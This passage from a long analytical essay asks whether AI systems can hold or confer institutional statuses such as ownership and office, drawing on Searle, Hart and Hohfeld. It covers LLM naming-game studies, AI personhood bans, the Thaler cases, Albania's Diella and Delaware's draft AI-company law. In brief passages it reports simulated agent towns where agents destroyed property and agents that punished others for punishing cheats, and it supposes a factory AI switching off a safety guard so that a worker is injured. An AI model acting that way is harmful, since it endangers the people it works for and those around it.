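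The surprise is well documented, and it is hard to explain if everyone's hostility to the Shah was already visible. It is weaker evidence for the details of the model, because Kuran chose revolutions that people had failed to foresee, and nobody could observe Iranians' private limits beforehand. If the theory is right, observers can infer very little from widespread public obedience about how long it will last.

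### Whose acceptance matters most

Some people's refusal matters more than others'. Kuran's model gives each person a weight, and he remarks that a lieutenant stationed in the capital is bound to have more weight than a peasant in an isolated region. In the factory, a payroll clerk who refuses to process wages harms the director more than a packer who refuses to pack.

Legal powers depend most on acceptance by officials, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). He traces what makes a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council valid. The by-law is valid because the council made it under powers that a minister's order gave it. The order is valid because a statute allowed the minister to make it, and the statute is valid under the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes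 that rule valid.

Hart calls the last link the rule of recognition, the rule officials use to identify which other rules are law. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether this rule is legally valid, just as it made no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long. The rule exists only because courts, officials and others use it.

According to Hart, a legal system needs people in general to obey the laws and officials to treat the rule of recognition as a shared standard, criticising one another for departing from it. People can obey from any motive, including fear and inertia, and many of them will have no idea how anyone identifies a valid law. If judges each followed the rule of recognition merely as a private habit, they would have no common ground for correcting a court that began to use a different test, and citizens would eventually face contradictory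 orders. Hart admits that a society in which only officials accepted the rules might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he still thinks it could have a legal system.

For land and companies, Hart's officials are much the same people as Tuomela's "operative" members. But the director's everyday authority also depends on her staff, because a court can confirm that she holds the post but can't run the machines if they stay at home.

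The philosopher David Hume reached a similar view of rulers in the eighteenth century. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he asks how a few people so easily govern the many, who are always stronger. He answers that governments rest on opinion. People may think that the government benefits them, that it has a right to rule, or that property owners have a right to what they own. He applies this to the harshest governments too. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

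Étienne de La Boétie went further two centuries earlier, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and relies on the people he rules to spy and fight for him. He concluded that if they stop supporting the tyrant, he will fall without being attacked, like a great statue whose pedestal has been pulled away.

In the obedience game, the director's authority would end if the whole staff stopped obeying her at once, but a worker who stops alone gives up 3 and changes almost nothing. Each worker could want her gone and still have good reason to turn up and follow orders. La Boétie is therefore wrong to think that people can end a ruler's power without losing anything, just by wanting to.

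La Boétie is more convincing when he turns to the people around the tyrant. He argues that guards protect a tyrant less than they appear to, and that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. In his account, a chain of people who profit keeps the tyrant in power. Five or six people have direct influence over him, six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred find posts for six thousand more. The numbers are rhetorical, but the structure is plausible, and it helps with the problem of the lone worker, because six people who see one another every day can find out what the others think and agree to act together far more easily than a million can.

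### Fear

Searle holds that all political power comes from below, through the statuses that people accept. *Deontic Powers and Reasons to Act Independently of Desire* (Lucena Cid, 2024) recounts an objection from the political theorist Felix Oppenheim, that many people obey because they are afraid, and "acceptance" is too polite a word for this. Oppenheim thinks Searle's view idealises Western democracies. Citizens may obey the law because they recognise its authority, but they may also obey to avoid punishment or because it suits them.

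Oppenheim is right about many of the people subject to a power. Searle himself says that a slave has no reason to obey the slave owner except prudence. The whip and the locked door matter far more to the slave than the owner's legal title.

The usual reply to explanations based on force is that the enforcers' own obedience also needs explaining. Suppose that the director hires ten guards, and that the staff obey only because they fear the guards. She could not frighten 100 people by herself, so she depends on the guards to follow her orders, and they must have some reason to do so. Hume makes the general point that a tyrant's own strength "can reach but a small way", and that any further power he has must rest on our own opinion or on the opinion we presume others to have.

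The guards could also obey from fear. Each might obey because he expects the other nine to beat him if he doesn't. Their obedience would be stable in the same way as general obedience among the staff, even if every guard privately thought the director had no right to command anyone. The reply therefore doesn't show that a ruler needs anyone's approval, or even anyone's sincere belief in her right to rule.

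But the guards still need to agree on whose orders they are enforcing. If five of them began treating the deputy as the director, they would start punishing people for disobeying him. Fear gives each guard a motive to go along with the others, and the status of director determines whose orders they all enforce. This is a thin kind of acceptance, but it goes beyond giving in to a mugger, whose threat works even if nobody agrees on who he is. The argument assumes that the enforcers are people who could refuse, which would not be true if machines did their work.

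### Withdrawing recognition

When an office has rules for removing its holder, people can withdraw recognition from the holder without a revolt. If the company's shareholders vote to dismiss the director, the registrar removes her name and the bank stops honouring her signature. The vote gives all the staff the same public reason to stop obeying her on the same day, so they don't have to guess what their colleagues will do. The office survives, and the next director takes it over.

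Without such a procedure, or when people ignore it, a status may not end at any definite moment. Hart describes courts that go on applying the old law during an enemy occupation or a revolution, although their orders no longer have any effect. He doubts that anyone can say exactly when such a legal system ceases to exist, especially while it might still be restored. A Russian exile might go on claiming an estate under Tsarist inheritance rules long after people in Russia had stopped enforcing them.

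The same can happen on a small scale in the factory. After the shareholders' vote, the staff might keep following the dismissed director for weeks, as long as each expected the others to. But the bank would already be refusing her payment orders, so she could not pay the 100 staff from the company's account.

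## Whether an AI system can bear a status or help confer one

After the shareholders dismiss a director, they can appoint anyone who meets the conditions for the post. An AI system might not meet them because it lacks a capacity that a director or an owner needs. AI agents may also work among the staff, at the bank and in the land registry, and it isn't obvious that they can accept anyone's status.

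### Searle on computers

Searle is at least as well known for his Chinese room argument, published in 1980, as for his theory of institutions. In the argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers that satisfy them, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand anything just by running a program, since it too only handles symbols according to rules. In his terms, it has no intentionality of its own, because its symbols are about something only for the people who use it.

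A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but an AI system might be able to own a factory even if Searle is right, since a twenty-euro note has a status without understanding anything. The formula "We accept (S has power (S does A))" does require S to act, and perhaps only a being with intentions can act in the full sense. But a company can sell land because certain people's signatures count as the company's, and a similar rule could make an AI system's output count as a sale.

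Searle requires understanding from whoever assigns a status. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (Cunha, Hübner and de Brito, 2021) cites his point that a thing can have a function only if someone is capable of understanding what it is for. So if Searle is right that computers lack understanding, AI systems might still hold statuses, but they could not help create them through acceptance.

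### Duties and moral reasons

A director, unlike a banknote, has duties. A duty is a reason to act, so it is hard to see how something that can't recognise reasons could have a duty.

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues on similar grounds that robots can't hold offices. He thinks a robot can fill an organisational role, which is just a regular part in joint work, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. Institutional roles, such as teacher or police officer, also come with rights and duties. Many of these are moral because they derive from the good the institution exists to provide. For example, a police officer's right to arrest people derives partly from the community's need for security. Miller argues that robots can't have the duties, and so can't hold the role, because they can't recognise moral considerations or act for their sake.

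Miller objects to programming robots with physical stand-ins for moral ideas. Instead of "do not kill innocent people", for example, a military robot might have a rule against firing at anything on two legs that isn't carrying a weapon. He argues that spies and terrorists would change their appearance to defeat such rules. Moral principles also depend on one another, so whether a risk to civilians is acceptable depends partly on whether the attack is necessary. He adds that people in important offices help decide what an institution's aims mean. In 1945, American leaders had to decide what would count as winning the war, and no earlier case could have settled the question.

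Miller limits these claims to existing robots, and some of them are now out of date. He says that robots can do only specialised tasks under precise rules, which doesn't describe Luna, the agent that runs the shop in San Francisco. An agent built on a language model can also discuss whether a dismissal is fair, even if no one has defined fairness for it in physical terms.

Miller could still object that such an agent doesn't care whether the dismissal is fair, but some human directors don't care either, and their signatures bind their companies. He might answer that they are not really directors, just as he said earlier that an accredited surgeon who cannot operate is not really a surgeon. Even if he is right, the bank will carry out their payment orders.

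The argument is also stronger for some positions than for others. A judge has to weigh moral considerations every day, while the owner of an empty field has to do little more than pay the tax on it. An AI system could therefore be unfit to be a judge but still able to own land.

### Companies, idols and rivers

Companies already own land and have duties, although no company has a mind the way a person does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can still have beliefs and aims of its own. Suppose the factory's three investors agree to buy a new press only if demand is rising and the bank will lend them the money.

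| | Is demand rising? | Will the bank lend? | Buy the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second investor | Yes | No | No |
| Third investor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each investor is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority still votes against buying. To be consistent, the company must sometimes take a position that most of its members reject. It might, for example, let the first two votes settle the third and buy the press. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes need not match the majority's on every question. They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about the options, and controls which one it takes. Consciousness is not one of these conditions, so an AI system might meet them too.

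Miller could reply that a company's moral judgements all come from the human beings inside it. That is a fair reply about companies, but temple idols are a harder case. Courts in India have long treated Hindu idols as able to own property and to sue. In 1925, the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India, heard a family dispute over whether one member could move an idol to his own house when his turn came to worship it. The judges held that the idol's will about its location deserved respect, and that someone with no interest in the dispute should represent it. Similarly, in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with its own rights. Two people act in its name, one nominated by the government and one by Māori tribes with interests in the river.

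Idols and rivers can hold rights without understanding anything, because people can do the understanding for them, but they are a weaker precedent for AI systems than they seem. An idol can't lease out its land until a human manager signs something, and a court can question or replace that manager. An AI agent can read the lease, negotiate the rent and send the signed copy itself. That makes it a far more capable holder than an idol, but people who accept that an idol owns land haven't thereby accepted a nonhuman owner that acts without a human in between.

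### Entitlements in everyday work

Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, starts with cooperation between individuals, which doesn't depend on courts. Arnold and Anita are building a house together, and Arnold arrives late and has forgotten Anita's safety gloves. Anita is entitled to criticise him and expect an apology. Löhr then supposes that Anita is a robot with no consciousness. When she criticises Arnold, he still learns what he has to do if he wants her to keep working, and when he apologises, he still signals that he will do it. Löhr suggests that words such as "entitled" apply correctly wherever they help agents cooperate in this way, and therefore apply to the robot.

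This holds only for a robot that can assess whether a criticism is justified, respond to it, and refuse to cooperate. A simple machine that speeds up whenever Arnold tells it to is not entitled to a reason. Löhr doesn't claim that his robot could vote or that its owner could no longer switch it off.

The argument's weak point is the inference that a useful way of talking is also correct, which Löhr says only is not implausible. Someone could agree that Arnold would be wise to bring the gloves but deny that he owes the robot anything. The argument works better for informal authority like Sally's, which people create just by treating someone as the boss. If the factory's staff apologise to an AI scheduler for being late and stop a machine when the scheduler objects, the scheduler has some authority over them, even if no official knows about it.

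Mark Coeckelbergh doesn't make a robot's moral status depend on its having particular abilities. In *How to Do Robots with Words* (2023), he draws on Searle's idea of declarations to argue that people who talk about a robot's moral status are partly creating it as well as describing something. His earlier work similarly bases a robot's standing on its relations with people. Löhr contrasts his own view with such relational theories. He reads these theories as giving people a subjective reason to ascribe rights to robots, but not as showing that robots have those rights.

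Critics of relational views also worry that people could lose their moral status if everyone around them talked as if they had none. This is much the same objection that Miller and Hindriks made to Searle about human rights, and it is a good one. It is less of a problem for a performative view of offices, because people can make a robot a manager by treating it as one, even though they can't make it capable of suffering by talking about it.

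### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

"Could an AI system have rights?" is several questions, because people use the word "right" for different things. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four of them in the 1910s and matched each with the other party's position.

| Holder's position | What it means | Other party's position | Example from the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
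| Claim | Someone owes the holder something | A duty | The supplier has to deliver electricity |
| Liberty | The holder has no duty to refrain | No claim that the holder refrain | The owner may leave the yard empty |
| Power | The holder can change rights or duties | A liability to have them changed | The director can sign a contract for the company |
| Immunity | Others cannot change the holder's rights or duties | No power to change them | A neighbour cannot sell the owner's land |

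Claims and immunities require nothing from their holder, so an idol can have both. Using a liberty requires the ability to act, which an AI agent has. An AI agent differs most from an idol in the powers it could exercise. An idol that owns property needs a manager to choose tenants and sign leases, while an AI agent could do both itself if people accepted a rule that made its signature count, regardless of current statutes.

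Duties are harder for an AI system to bear, though some are harder than others. A supplier who is owed money needs to be paid, whether or not the debtor feels any obligation. If an AI system had a bank account in its own name, a court could order the bank to pay the supplier from it, much as it could with a company's account. A duty to keep a factory safe is harder because the holder has to notice dangers and respond to them.

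It also helps if the holder of a status has something to lose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses "stake" to mean anything an agent acts as if it cares about. The paper argues that language models have no stake in their own survival, but can act as if things matter to them because of their instructions or training. One can test whether a penalty affects such a stake by making the penalty harsher and observing what the agent does. If the agent changes how it apologizes but otherwise behaves the same, the penalty isn't working.

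Asking whether the threat of a penalty changes what an AI director does seems a better test than asking whether it understands. If the threat of a fine made the director repair a dangerous machine, the staff could rely on its duty to them roughly as they rely on a human director's. If the threat changed nothing, they would have to rely on its assets or on the people who could switch it off.

### Conventions among language models

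Whether AI systems can help create a status is a separate question from whether they can bear one. Searle's view of computers would exclude AI systems from the "we" in "We accept". Hindriks and Guala require only a rule that participants can represent and have reason to follow. Language models can put rules into words, and researchers have tested whether groups of them can settle on one.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents, all running the same model, play a naming game:

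1. The experimenters' program picks two agents at random.
2. Each chooses a letter from the same list of ten without knowing what the other will choose.
3. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent can see the results of its own last five turns when it next plays.

Each agent was told to maximise its own points and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. The experimenters used four models, three from Meta's Llama family and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. With each model, the groups came to agree on a single letter, and with all but the least advanced model they did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

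Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with just two letters, Q and M, in Llama 3.1. On its first turn an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After one failure it nearly always switched. After two failures, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore came up slightly more often, so agents had more success with it and used it more, and it became the group's preference.

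One objection is that the models had read about the naming game in training and were only repeating what they knew. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the game is a standard way to study how groups form conventions, and that the aim was to see how groups of models behave in it. The objection has some force, since a model that recognises the game will know that the goal is to match. But 24 agents couldn't work out from this which letter to choose, and groups also reached agreement when the options were random strings of characters.

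### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. With one Llama model, one such agent in a group of 48, or about 2%, was enough to change the whole group's convention. With another model, it took 67%. Comparable experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker of two letters without outside pressure.

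Later work confirms that AI systems have no single threshold for changing a convention. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models changed convention when 20% of agents held out for the alternative, five changed only at 30% or more, two never changed at any share tested, and two never formed a convention.

The threshold also depends on which convention is replacing which. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) combined experiments on language models with a mathematical model of large groups, using names of emotions as the options. For one pair of words, 3% of agents could move a DeepSeek group from the first to the second, but moving it back took more than 63%. A small group could sometimes get around a high threshold by first moving everyone to a third word, but fewer than a tenth of the routes through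 one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

The position of committed agents in a network also matters. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on networks in which a few had many more contacts than the rest. The agents followed choice probabilities taken from four language models. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they had the most contacts, 16% when they were in random positions, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. As in Kuran's model, some participants have more influence than others, although here only because they have more contacts.

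### From a convention to a right

Anagnou and Salge count the shared letter as a norm because the agents reward and penalise one another's choices, and because different groups can end up with different letters. They point out that the experimenters created the agents' stake by telling them to maximise points. A follow-up in 2026 found that above a certain size, groups of the same model always settle on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge no longer call the result a norm in groups above the threshold. It might still be a convention in Lewis's sense, since in some cases the other word would also be stable if everyone were already using it.

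The shared word doesn't give anyone a right in either case. An agent that chooses the wrong letter makes its partner lose 50 points, but it doesn't wrong its partner, and no one owns anything in the game.

Suppose instead that 24 agents share a machine, and a register names one of them as its owner. If the others stay away only because a clash would cost them points, they have at most a rule like Hindriks and Guala's rule for using land. There would be better evidence that they recognised ownership if they:

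- left the machine alone even when they could use it without penalty;
- objected when one agent used it without the owner's permission, although they lost nothing themselves;
- treated the owner's permission, or a sale, as changing who may use it;
- stopped treating an agent as the owner when they found that its entry in the register was a forgery.

The naming-game experiments don't test any of this. Experiments with punishment come closer, because agents in them respond to how others treat third parties. Anagnou and Salge describe one in which agents came to punish those who failed to punish cheats. But in two of ten runs with agents told to be very bold and vengeful, nearly all the agents cheated and punished those who punished cheating. The experimenters think this was because the agents saw such punishment as disrupting order.

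Agents have more to disagree about in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulated town built to study groups of AI agents over weeks. The agents talk, work, vote and make laws. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that a town of ten agents running on Grok lost all of them within four days. A town running on Gemini kept all ten, though towards the end its agents came into conflict and destroyed property. These towns show that agents can vote for laws and still fail to live together under them, but there are too few towns to show which model is better at keeping laws.

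Agents come closer to conferring a status when they vote for a law than when they agree on a letter. But one party runs all the agents in the town and the software that applies the rules. If the software prevents what a law forbids, the law works whether or not the agents accept it, as Searle's wall did before it decayed. The agents' acceptance is also unnecessary in the programs that Cunha and colleagues study, where a rule might make one agent a buyer and its transfer a payment. Those statuses can come entirely from the programmer who wrote the rule.

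### When people and AI systems decide together

In a real factory, AI agents would work alongside people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 with different shares of AI agents. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired members described the same abstract shape, saw each other's description and received a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

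| Share of AI agents | Agreement at the end, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

When only a few participants were AI agents, the agents tended to adapt to the people. When agents made up 75% of the group, the people adapted to the agents, and in the middle range neither side adapted fully. Groups with few agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", whereas groups with many agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People generally resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but at 75% this resistance disappeared. People in those groups accepted the final description without liking it, as the tenant accepts the landlord, and agreed with it less than people in groups with few agents did.

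The result for 75% comes from groups with only six people each, and all the agents came from one family of models. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) also found that pairs of people and pairs of AI systems formed conventions, but mixed pairs consistently failed to. The two findings are compatible if people adapt to AI systems mainly because the systems outnumber them, which cannot happen in a pair.

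The number of AI agents could affect obedience in the same way. In the game with the new director, 41 dutiful workers were enough to keep the other 59 obeying. AI agents that follow whoever the owners appoint could replace those 41 workers, if their work counts as much as a person's. They would help keep the director in office even if they didn't understand what a director was.

Creating an office or changing the rules for holding one requires more than this, and people can give AI systems a formal part in the process. Kennedy and Phillips (2023), in *The Participation Game*, propose a test based on a parlour game. Four to six players, at least one of them openly an AI system, are given a letter and have to think of a word beginning with it for each of several categories. For "fowl" and the letter F, a player might write "flamingo". If anyone objects to a word, the players argue about it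 and then decide by majority vote. An approved word earns two points, or one if another player also chose it. To win, an AI system has to persuade people who know it is a machine of what should count as what.

Kennedy and Phillips borrow Searle's slogan "no language, no deontology" to explain why such arguments matter outside the game. Their game is a proposal and doesn't settle whether AI systems understand the categories they argue about. But the AI player's vote counts because the human players have accepted rules that count it, and by accepting them they gave it a power in Hohfeld's sense. Shareholders could similarly give an AI system a vote on the next director. If it cast the deciding vote, the winner would be the director even if Searle is right that the system doesn't understand what a director is.

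## What governments and courts now recognise

Most rules about who can own land or run a company predate AI agents, and lawmakers have begun to revise them in opposite directions. Four American states bar AI systems from being legal persons, while officials in Delaware have drafted a law that would let an AI system manage a company. A legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings and companies are legal persons, so either can own a factory.

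### States that bar AI personhood

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the ban's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels full of robot sex workers.

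North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. By then AI had become the main subject. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) justifies the bill partly by citing companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run AI systems for public office.

Idaho's law forbids granting personhood to an AI system. Utah's forbids governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for an AI system, under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024). The other two laws exclude AI by definition. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* changes the definition of "person" in the state's code to cover individuals, organisations and government bodies but not AI. Tennessee's definition excludes algorithms, software, hardware and "any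 type of machine", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

Utah's wording fits Hart's view that legal powers depend on what officials accept. A county recorder there would have to refuse to register an AI system as the owner of the factory site, even if the seller, the bank and all 100 staff wanted it. The ban doesn't apply to people outside government, so the staff could follow an AI scheduler's instructions without breaking it.

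A state without a ban doesn't recognise AI owners either, because its property rules are still written for owners that are human beings or organisations, and an AI system is neither. A ban makes it harder for judges to stretch the word "person" to cover an AI system, as courts in India stretched it to cover idols. It doesn't change the legal status of companies. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of corporations and other business entities the state already recognised, so an AI system there could still direct a company that is itself a legal person.

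The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that each of these laws closes the question permanently. This seems too strong, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute or make an exception to it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* makes the better objection that the bans do little about the harms that prompted them. A child can become attached to a chatbot whether or not anyone can sue it, and courts already have ways to hold several parties responsible for one injury.

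More bans may follow. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood or AI consciousness, including the four that enacted them, and finds that many of the bills share nearly the same text. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law about AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations. An Ohio bill would deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that Ohio's legislators would probably miss their December deadline.

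In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law under which an AI system could not be a person and nobody could use one as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the aim as ensuring that people can't escape responsibility just because they used AI to carry out a crime. The part about liability matters more in practice. If an AI system running a factory switched off a safety guard and a worker lost a hand, everyone could agree that the system was not a person and still disagree about which human, if any, had committed a crime.

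### Inventors, authors and speakers

Most court rulings on whether AI systems can hold institutional power come from cases brought by Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist. He applied for patents in several countries on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor of both. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor, because the Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual". The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in December 2023.

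Thaler also argued in Britain that even if DABUS could not hold any rights, he was entitled to a patent because he owned the machine, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court rejected this too, so nobody could get a patent on the basis he had put forward. The judges noted that the case might have gone differently if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool, so the practical lesson for most applicants is to name a human inventor.

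In 2021, South Africa granted Thaler a patent that names DABUS as inventor. Its patent office doesn't examine applications in depth, so the grant is poor evidence that South African law allows an AI inventor. The patent belongs to Thaler. Being named as an inventor is a status, but it would not by itself have allowed DABUS to sell or license anything.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another US appeals court ruled that a picture made entirely by one of Thaler's AI systems could not be copyrighted because an author must be human. The judges reasoned from the rest of the Copyright Act, in which authors own property, sign documents, and die and leave heirs. A company can count as the author of what its employees create, so the law does give author status to non-humans, but only when a human created the work. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

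These judges were interpreting statutes, and none of them had to decide whether an AI system can think or create. A legislature could change the results by redefining "inventor" or "author".

Companies have also tried to get constitutional protection for what their chatbots produce. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Even if the company had won, the right would have belonged to its users, not to the chatbot. Stanger and Schneier object that companies treat a chatbot's output as protected speech when they are sued, but distance themselves from it when it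 embarrasses them.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. He said it would take charge of public procurement and make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents.

On Searle's theory, a prime minister who calls something a minister may be making it one, if the right people accept the declaration. President Bajram Begaj's decree, however, only gave Prime Minister Rama responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. Parliament then approved Rama's government. The opposition protested that an AI minister was unconstitutional, and Diella addressed the members by video.

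The legal powers therefore stayed with Rama. A minister can ordinarily sign orders, vote in cabinet and answer to parliament, and parliament or a court can hold a minister to account. The decree gave Diella no such powers or duties. Diella is the reverse of Miller's accredited surgeon, who had every right that goes with the job but could not operate. Diella might become very good at comparing bids and still have no right to award a contract.

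Diella could still have influence. If officials routinely approved its recommendations, it would affect which companies got contracts, though the awards would still rest on a human official's authority. The title seems to have worked mainly as publicity. In October 2025 Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party. In December anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, it points to a weakness in the original idea. People who control an AI system's software and data can influence its recommendations, and calling the system a minister doesn't prevent that.

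### What the Delaware draft would create

Delaware's proposal comes much closer to giving an AI system a real office. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities, and that societies can separate them and confer only the ones that solve a particular problem. The Delaware draft is a good example of this.

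Nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, have their legal home in Delaware. The draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated early June. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027, and the bill would then need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. No AI agent currently holds any position under it.

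The draft would create a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company or AIC, and allow it only within a supervised trial:

1. An existing Delaware organisation applies to a committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice.
2. If the committee approves, the organisation forms an AIC and becomes its only member, which means its owner.
3. The member puts in cash and designates an AI agent as the manager.
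4. The AIC does business with other organisations, after warning them that it is part of a temporary test which the state does not endorse.
5. The test ends within 24 months, and the member winds it down.

The company rules would also let an individual be the member, but the trial rules allow only organisations. An AIC can't own another AIC.

The AI agent's status comes from the definitions. "Manager" means the AI agent that the member has designated to run the business. "Person" has its usual legal meaning but also covers an AI agent "when used with respect to the manager". So the agent would be a person only in its role as manager. In Hindriks's terms, Delaware would change the base rule for who can be a manager but not the rule for who can be an owner.

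A manager who signs contracts has to know and intend things, and courts could argue for years about whether an AI agent does. The draft avoids most of this argument by presuming that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training of the AI Agent". It also presumes that the agent intended whatever it did and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If the factory's agent had a maintenance report showing that a press was dangerous, the injured worker's lawyer would not have to prove that the agent understood the report. The presumption about knowledge is very wide, though. A language model can derive a great deal from its training if someone asks it the right question, so a court might find that an AIC "knew" about an obscure chemical hazard that never came up in its work.

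### An office without ownership

If an AIC owned the factory, the draft would divide up the rights as follows.

| Right or position | Who would have it |
|---|---|
| Running the business from day to day | The AI agent, as manager |
| Owning the land, the machines and the money in the bank | The AIC |
| Owning the AIC and receiving its profits | The member |
| Suing in the AIC's name to enforce its rights | The member only |
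| Enforcing the operating agreement, the company's internal rules | The AIC and the member |
| Choosing the agent and changing its training | The member |
| Closing the AIC voluntarily | The member |

The AI agent holds an office but no property. It could order steel and sell the finished parts. It could even decide to pay out profits, but only to the member. Only living human beings and certain kinds of Delaware organisation can be members, so the agent could never buy the AIC from its owner.

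In Hohfeld's terms, the agent's office is one-sided. The agent has powers, because its decisions can bind the company, and duties, because it must follow the operating agreement and keep a signed record of every action. But it has no claims against the member and no immunity from being retrained. It cannot enforce the operating agreement, and it cannot have the AIC sue the member, since only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name.

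Advocates of the draft have described this last point loosely. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the company can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction". The draft doesn't let the agent sue to enforce the company's rights, although the agent could presumably manage the defence when somebody else sues the company.

It is also unclear whether an AIC could employ the factory's 100 staff directly, because in the trial it may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an organisation and not an individual. The AIC might have to hire them through a staffing company, which would then be their employer.

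### Capital, termination and time limits

The financial rules are meant to ensure that someone who wins a case against an AIC can collect. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital. An AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities plus that minimum, and it would have to hold at least the minimum in cash or something close to it. If the minimum is $1 million and the factory owes $4 million, it needs more than $5 million in assets, including at least $1 million in cash or something close to it. If an accident then exposes it to another $3 million in likely claims, it needs more than $8 million.

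The member must add money when the AIC runs short of capital, and the draft lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this could expose the member to very large losses, because every big claim against the AIC would leave it short of capital. But under another clause, the AIC alone is liable for its debts. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for companies to take part, so he presumably didn't intend the duty to be read literally. The shield does not protect a member who uses the AIC for fraud or knowingly lets it operate outside its stated purpose.

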